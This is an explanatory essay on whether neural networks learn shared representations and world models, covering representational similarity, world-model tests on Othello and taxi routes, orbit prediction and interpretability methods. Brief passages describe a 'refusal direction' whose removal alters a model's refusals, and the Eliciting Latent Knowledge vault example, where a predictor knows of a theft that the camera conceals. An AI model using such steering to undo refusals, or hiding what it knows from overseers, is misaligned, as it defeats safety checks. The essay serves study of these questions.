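Training made the networks less alike. This is probably because even a random network tends to give similar vectors to similar inputs, so untrained networks preserve the similarities already in the text. As they learn, they develop different ways of processing that text. A high similarity score between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same thing, unless it exceeds their score before training.

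However, architecture can't explain the agreement between vision models and language models. Nothing in an untrained vision model indicates that photographs of a dog and a wolf have similar captions. Any neighbours the two kinds of model share beyond chance must therefore come mostly from learning.

Usama and Chang also found that the language models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). We would expect the opposite if networks became alike by representing the world accurately. In mathematics, the models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76), perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. The CKA values are uncalibrated, but neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems overall.

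*Shared tasks* may also make networks' representations more alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope. The predictors had the same design, but each received its input from a different frozen vision model. Training usually made the predictors' representations less alike at first than those of the vision models. Later, the representations of most predictors that used transformer-based vision models became more alike again.

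The representations of a predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional network, remained unlike those of the other predictors. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but it also performed worst in four of the five environments, so a believer in the Anna Karenina scenario could reply that it had not learned enough. In longer training runs, the other predictors' representations did not keep growing steadily more similar.

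Details of training can decide whether networks match. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The data again fixes the representation only up to an invertible linear map. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size passed the tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA, and unlimited data did not help. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably from about 4,000 examples on. Since engineers use similar training methods, some agreement between their networks may come from those methods.

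Bangachev and colleagues suggest that networks learn from the data which attributes each object has, for example that a dog is an animal and has fur, and represent the object by adding up one vector for each attribute. Different networks give the attributes different weights and directions. Two objects with many attributes in common will then be neighbours in every good network, but the exact distance between them will vary.

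Two of their findings support this. First, when they extracted such attributes from vision and language models, the attributes often matched better than the original embeddings did. Second, text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The error seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as errors usually do when a sample grows, so a word a hundred times as common would have about a tenth of the error. At least some disagreement therefore seems to be noise that more data would remove, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But more data of the same kind also brings networks closer to whatever is peculiar to that kind of data.

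### The world or the human record of it?

Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from pictures that people took and texts that people wrote. People photograph what interests them and write captions about what they think is worth mentioning. In the formula for the idealised learner, *P*(*x*′ | *x*) is therefore the probability that two things occur together in these pictures and texts, which may differ from how often they occur together in the world. If photographers like to show dogs on beaches, vision models and language models could both learn to associate dogs with beaches more strongly than the time dogs actually spend there would justify.

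*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* offers an alternative to the Platonic representation hypothesis. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. A network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its data, architecture and training objective. Under this hypothesis, two systems share representations to the extent that such constraints overlap. Today's networks would then resemble one another and human brains because people designed them for human purposes.

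If all good networks approach a single optimum, the remaining differences between them should be errors that shrink as the networks improve, whereas if networks adapt to different constraints, the differences should be systematic and useful, and may persist. For example, a network for recognising dog breeds and one for detecting tumours pick out different features because their tasks differ, not because either network is making an error.

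The gap between vision and language models fits the Umwelt hypothesis better than the Platonic one. It stopped shrinking when the captions became longer, and the vision models and the language models were each consistent about the details on which the two groups disagreed. Koepke and colleagues describe the two groups as having distinct Umwelten with overlapping coarse structure. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that the models are still too weak, or that a caption of any length omits part of what a picture shows.

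The Umwelt hypothesis also has a weakness. We can attribute any agreement to overlapping constraints and any disagreement to differing ones, so the hypothesis makes predictions only if we specify beforehand which constraints matter. It is also compatible with the world causing some of the agreement. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, and any animal that moves has reason to represent one. Under the hypothesis, such universal representations can exist, but they are overlaps between particular ways of life rather than steps towards one best model.

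Some critics find the Platonic claim unclear regardless of the measurements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects that representations can't converge to the underlying reality, because it is not itself a representation. The claim avoids this objection if it is read as convergence to a shared model *of* reality, but it then needs an account of what makes this a model of reality and not of the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls for such an account and suggests that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions controls for coincidences but not for these correlations, because a habit among photographers that affects both pictures and captions still links the correct pairs.

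A better test would train networks on data that people neither selected nor described, such as smells or the echoes that reach a bat, and on tasks that are not human ones. If the neighbourhoods in these networks came to match those in image and text models as all of them improved, shared human data could not explain the match. If these networks formed a separate cluster instead, the agreement measured so far would look more like a similarity among networks built for human purposes.

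## Does a network that predicts well model the process behind its data?

Nobody has a complete description of the process that produces photographs and captions, so it is hard to tell whether networks that agree about them are right about the world. Researchers do know the process behind a board game, a street grid or a simulated solar system, so they can train a network on observations of that process and compare what the network learns with the process itself.

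### Equal accuracy, different models

Accurate predictions on familiar data don't show whether a network models the process that produced the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may have different inductive biases and therefore behave differently on data from other sources.

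One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore fix this difference, but not β or *D*. For example, these two epidemics look the same at first:

| β | *D* | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
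|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 4.5% |

In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the learned values depended on the initial value of *D*, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

They found the same problem in real data when they built 1,000 models to predict the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used one variant from each cluster. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy rank among British people barely predicted its rank among the others (the rank correlation was 0.135).

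The researchers also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies scored an average of 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points. They differed more on *stress tests*, which use inputs deliberately chosen to be different from the ordinary test pictures.

Some failures on new data have causes other than underspecification. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks improve predictions on the training data, so every network that maximises its accuracy there will use them, and all the copies will fail in the same way. If copies fail in different ways, the training data probably left the choice between them open.

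### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they edited this activity to change a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board.

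Linear probes did poorly at recovering the board state at first because researchers used them to look for black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues then looked for discs belonging to the player about to move and to the opponent, and linear probes worked. The network predicts moves for both players, so it can use the same calculation on every turn if it represents the board this way. Anyone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no simple model of the board.

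### When do two histories lead to the same state?

Even a network that always predicts a legal move may not be tracking the state of the game. In a simple example, a trolley holds at most two boxes. A worker can add a box (A) if there is room, and can empty the trolley (E) at any time.

| State | Possible moves | State after A | State after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | A, E | half full | empty |
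| Half full | A, E | full | empty |
| Full | E | – | empty |

This is a *deterministic finite automaton*, which has a finite number of states and a rule for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. Suppose a network learns from lists of moves that start with an empty trolley. An empty trolley and a half-full one allow the same next moves, so to find out whether the network distinguishes them, we have to check its predictions two moves ahead. AA is possible from the empty trolley but not from the half-full one.

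According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest possible automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define two tests:

- *Compression:* if two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. A and AAEA both leave the trolley half full, so the network should treat them alike.
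- *Distinction:* if two histories lead to different states, the network should allow different continuations. It should allow AA after E, but not after A.

Here the network "allows" a continuation if it gives each move in the continuation more than some minimum probability. The tests use only the network's predictions, so the results don't depend on how the network encodes the states or what anyone calls them.

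The researchers also give an extreme example of how misleading it can be to check only whether a program's next move is legal. In a game, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### A street map from taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by the turns of the ride. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

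The networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. For journeys not in its training data, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The networks did much worse on compression, where a network with the true map would score 1. The researchers also simulated detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability.

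| Training routes | Compression | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% replaced | With 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, which suggests that the network's errors weren't random.

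The tests also distinguished two Othello networks that had looked about equally good. A network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's moves, the first still produced legal games 97% of the time, but the second only 5% of the time. Random games reach many positions that experts would avoid, just as random walks visit streets on few shortest routes. This variety probably explains why the networks trained on random data did better.

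### A good map that the network sometimes misreads

A network can behave wrongly for more than one reason. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map.

The researchers averaged the network's internal vectors over many visits to each intersection. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the network's current vector. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. A probe also correctly predicted where a turn would lead in 89% of cases at intersections left out of its training.

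To test whether the network used this map, they took scenes in which the taxi was one turn from its destination, subtracted the vector for its actual intersection, and added the vector for another intersection from which a different turn would reach the destination. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections.

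Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to how the network stores the map. It fits more than 4,500 intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens. The vector for a wrong intersection may then become the strongest, and the network may predict a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Most of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors.

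A network can fail the compression test even if it represents the state correctly. In all 146 pairs of histories examined, the network's internal activity indicated the correct shared intersection after both histories, but 94 pairs failed the test because the network lost track of its position later in the route. Moving the destination further away without changing the histories lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

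Reinforcing the correct vector after every turn removed only some of the errors, raising the score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69. Different training can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. One of these networks scored 0.71 for compression on the taxi task, compared with 0.65 for a standard network.

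The original conclusion still seems right for the networks that learned from shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other. The earlier probes scored higher partly because their scores were average accuracy over all positions, not the share of intersections they nearly always got right. But even these networks had an internal "compass" that encoded the direction of the destination, and changing it steered the taxi.

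### From orbits to forces

Kepler could predict planets' positions, but Newton's laws also explained their orbits and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. If it has, it should need only a little further training to predict other quantities that depend on the same masses, positions and velocities.

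A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. It was then trained further on 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer was a simple function of the Newtonian variables. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

In another test, they trained it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses and distances, the same program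 found the right law all five times.

A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so no learner could work out this force from orbits alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to predict. But the search program would return some formula even if the predictions followed no law, so the five formulas do not show that the network used five different laws.

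In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it would struggle to calculate distances and the forces that depend on them.

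Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions each network received. They used linear probes to look for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's account, and for the force on the planet, as in Newton's.

| Past positions available | How well probes recover the ellipse (*R*²) | How well probes recover the force (*R*²) |
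|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |

Newton's laws give the next position from only the last two, whereas an ellipse is easier to fit to a longer record. The networks that saw more positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise than applying Newton's laws.

The two kinds of network may therefore have learned the same orbits in different variables. All the planets in this simulation orbit the same sun, so we can calculate the force from the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and the ellipse from the planet's position and velocity. The two descriptions are equivalent as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a passing star pulled on it, a Newtonian model could add another force, but a model that just continues ellipses would go wrong.

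Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian networks would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation. They also used probes instead of repeating the original tests with small tasks, and a probe can find a quantity that the network never uses.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

New inputs exposed differences between the models in the earlier experiments, but they can't always do so. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that behave alike on every input. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every input.

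One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variations at a time. Nobody had set a goal, but many generations of small mutations produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew it into an ordinary layered network that does the same calculations. They then trained another network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

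We can also draw each internal unit's output as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetrical left to right from the early layers on, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the pictures form a disorganised patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, because several unrelated parts of the network do what one part could have done, and these parts interfere with one another.

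The evolved network is the process that generated the copy's training data. The copy predicts that data perfectly but works very differently from the process that generated it.

The copy may represent symmetry across combinations of units, like the learner whose latent variables each mixed brightness and size. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at other combinations of units and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The copy still seemed disorganised, while the evolved skull kept changing in meaningful ways. This makes a simple rotation unlikely, but a more complicated encoding remains possible.

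A more serious limitation is that the copy learned to draw only one picture. People using Picbreeder kept choosing networks whose descendants looked interesting, which favoured networks that were easy to vary, but the copy was under no such pressure. If it had learned to draw thousands of skulls, representing their symmetry once might have been more efficient.

### A partial model, shortcuts or unfamiliar variables?

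Some evidence suggests that networks learn just enough about a process to make the predictions they were trained on. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. What the networks had learned still helped with other tasks. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves could tell which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that had not.

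A partial model may also be a step towards a complete one. In one of the taxi networks that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the vectors for intersections indicated which turns were legal before they reliably distinguished individual intersections.

Others think that networks learn a collection of shortcuts, each of which works only in some situations. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis of an Othello network that found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model. The difference between shortcuts and a coherent model is not always clear, because a collection of shortcuts that gave the right predictions after every possible history would pass all the compression and distinction tests, as would a complete lookup table. In practice, shortcuts tend to fail in new situations, which may be why the networks trained on shortest routes did so badly with detours.

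A network may also have a correct model that uses variables researchers haven't thought of. This was true of the Othello network that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's. But we could defend almost any network this way if we could invent a new translation of its variables into ours after each failure. To avoid this, we can choose a translation first, then check whether it works on new data and correctly predicts what happens when we change the network's internal activity. The map in the random-walk network passed both checks, while the maps in the shortest-route networks mostly failed them.

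These explanations can apply to different parts of the same network. For instance, the shortest-route networks had a useful representation of direction but a poor one of the map's layout. Beckmann and colleagues therefore recommend asking how well a network represents its surroundings, tracks its position and plans routes, instead of whether it has a world model.

### What about larger models?

Most of these networks were small and learned only one task, so they may be a poor guide to today's largest models. In an older test of language models, from 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles when the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures consistency in such cases, was only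 0.21.

The 2025 orbit study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, with no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of their force predictions for the other positions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models, so they seem to have learned it but failed to apply it. Newer models might do much better.

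Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractured representations behind the errors might remain. We can't test this from behaviour alone if the larger models give the right answers.

The results for larger scientific models are mixed. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes studies of protein models whose internal features match known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. But in models of gene activity in single cells, the internal circuits reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. These models are also no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. This is expected if they learned mostly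 from passive observations.

Posner and colleagues conclude that training has to encourage networks to learn mechanisms, because studying a network afterwards can only reveal what it has already learned. They regard the orbit experiment as the starkest example of good prediction without a mechanism. Work by Liu and colleagues supports this proposal, since restricting a network to two past positions was enough to make the force easy to read from it. But the restriction also made its predictions worse, so choosing between the networks by accuracy would have meant picking the one that fits ellipses.

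## Can looking inside a network settle which concepts it uses?

A network's outputs may not show how it works, as with the two networks that drew the same skull. But researchers can also read every number inside a network exactly, change any of them and run it again as often as they like. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist being able to see and move every atom. However, the numbers aren't labelled with concepts, so someone has to decide what would count as a concept inside a network, and different decisions can lead to different answers.

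Researchers mostly use one of three tools, two of which are probes and circuits. A *probe*, like the ones that found the Othello board, uses the network's internal activity to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's units and connections that can produce a behaviour without the rest.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few entries from a long list. If **x** is the layer's activity for some input, the autoencoder approximates it as

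**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where the directions **d** and the offset **b** are the same for all inputs, and nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero for any one input. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty for using many entries. Researchers call the entries *features* and name each one after the texts that give it a large coefficient. They hope that features will be easier to interpret than single units, which often respond to several unrelated things.

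### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to let them try every explanation of certain kinds. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They first went through every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a unit's activity is the sum of the two inputs:

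| Inputs | Unit's activity | "On" means above 0.5 | "On" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

The unit computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one, and nothing in its activity favours either threshold. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total, even though the researchers did not count swapping 0 and 1 as a difference.

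They also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to units. We can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the units, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

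Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. In a much larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the test is easy to pass, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer behaviour rules out more explanations. But the two algorithms compute different intermediate values, and both passed the same intervention test. Choosing the smallest explanation still left more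 than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Two ways to add on a clock

An older case is more encouraging, because researchers could tell the rival algorithms apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around circles. On a clock face, the number *a* is at an angle of 30*a* degrees.

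The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, so the answer is 1. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. With *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

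Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the second formula makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on a clock face, the factor is cos 90° = 0. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to no particular slice. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when left with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

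Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both added perfectly. For each circle in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. In the other network, the scores for correct answers depended much less on the distance between the numbers, as expected from Clock. The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Clock needs multiplication, which attention in transformers can provide, so networks with weaker attention tended to learn Pizza. Some networks may have mixed the two, and others did not use circles at all.

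Looking inside therefore settled which of two precisely stated algorithms was the better description. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of 3 when divided by 5, is 8. Similarly, each group of units in these networks narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in all the sets. So whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the description.

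### Lists of features that don't match

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's true list of concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list *canonical* if it is unique and complete, and if none of its entries can be broken down further.

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some features reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, which means they added information it was missing. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other features increased the error because the smaller autoencoder already had their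 information, which was now counted twice.

Larger autoencoders can also replace separate concepts with combinations of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. The penalty on active features therefore favours the longer list, even though it obscures the colour that a blue square and a blue circle share.

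To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words that start with E, among others. Given descriptions of such entries, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so these breakdowns are approximate. But its entries resembled the features of smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that large autoencoders combine what small ones represent separately.

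Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features in a network. They trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its partner was similar both in what activated it and in the direction it contributed.

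| Network | Features in the autoencoder | Shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs were easier to interpret on average, and longer training increased the overlap between runs.

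The results also depended on the type of autoencoder, with older designs agreeing more across runs. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found that over 90% of features were shared. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a method can also give the same answer every time because of its own assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders that behave alike need not have reproducible features.

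Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to training, which can end at any of many locally good solutions. A single list might still have the lowest penalty overall, but the coloured shapes example gives reason to doubt that the network uses that list.

### What does "direction" mean?

Many researchers assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks represent concepts as directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this name covers several hypotheses. Which one someone means depends on which transformations they count as redescriptions of the same representation. A *group action* specifies a set of such transformations and how each changes the objects it applies to.

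Suppose a layer has two coordinates, (*h*₁, *h*₂), and we double the first one, while changing the next layer to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same. Now consider two things that people call the direction for politeness:

- A *displacement* is what we add to the activity to make the output more polite. If it was (1, 1), it becomes (2, 1).
- A *probe* measures politeness as a weighted sum. If this was *h*₁ + *h*₂, its weights were also (1, 1). In the new coordinates the same sum is ½(2*h*₁) + *h*₂, so the weights become (½, 1).

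The two vectors were identical before, but now the cosine of the angle between them is

(2 × ½ + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √1.25) = 0.8.

Researchers often compare probes and displacements by their cosine or add a probe's weights to a network's activity as if they were a displacement. Both practices assume that stretching one coordinate produces a different representation.

| If these changes make no difference | these properties are meaningful |
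|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map and any shift | which differences are parallel; how many dimensions a set of directions spans |
| Only rotations, reflections, shifts and even enlargement | also angles, nearest neighbours and CKA |
| Only rotations, reflections and shifts | also distances and the size of an intervention |

This is the problem of admissible transformations from Nozick's account of objectivity, but the network's design can partly settle it. In the attention mechanism, a model gives tokens *key* and *query* vectors and uses only the inner products between keys and queries. If we double one coordinate of every key and halve the same coordinate of every query, the model computes the same function, but the angles between keys change. The function therefore does not determine those angles. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding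 keys according to the angles between them. They don't question how well it works, but two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens.

Even a single study can switch between meanings of "direction". Arditi and colleagues extracted a vector that controls whether a language model refuses requests. They added it to the model's activity, an operation that depends on the vector's length. They also removed the activity's component along the vector, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions worked, and they reported a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but think the combined conclusion goes beyond what either result supports.

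The angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they say such facts concern one set of weights. Anyone who wants to generalise must check that the same geometry appears in other training runs. Almost any claim survives if we allow very few transformations, so claims that survive many of them are more informative.

### How far do interventions go?

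Forcing a lamp on helped to choose between models of the lamps, and researchers can intervene on any part of a network in the same way. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should claim only what their interventions support. They say researchers should state what quantity a claim is about, which interventions would reveal it, and which explanations would remain indistinguishable under those interventions. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

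| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses this information |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The layer influences refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |

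The difference between the first row and the second matters in practice. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older language model. Probes can find both parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT's internal activity. Removing the information about parts of speech made the model much worse at predicting words, but removing the information about phrase boundaries hardly affected its predictions, so it seems to have made little use of those boundaries.

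Interventions narrow down the candidates but may leave more than one. Even if changing a component changes the output, another component might have the same effect, and the original might not be necessary. The 159 matches in the XOR network had all passed intervention tests. An intervention can also put a network into a state that doesn't normally occur and activate a pathway it doesn't otherwise use, which can then be mistaken for part of how the network normally works.

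More varied interventions and data can distinguish more explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They also describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under suitable assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

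Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims about the inside of models, taken from 50 papers, and found that the wording of roughly half could imply more than the methods supported. This estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

### The translator and the human simulator

We could train a second network to extract the information a first network has inferred, instead of interpreting the first network ourselves. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) examines this idea with the example of a vault that contains a diamond. A network called the predictor learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may forecast the video correctly because its internal state represents the theft, but a person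 who watches the video will see a diamond.

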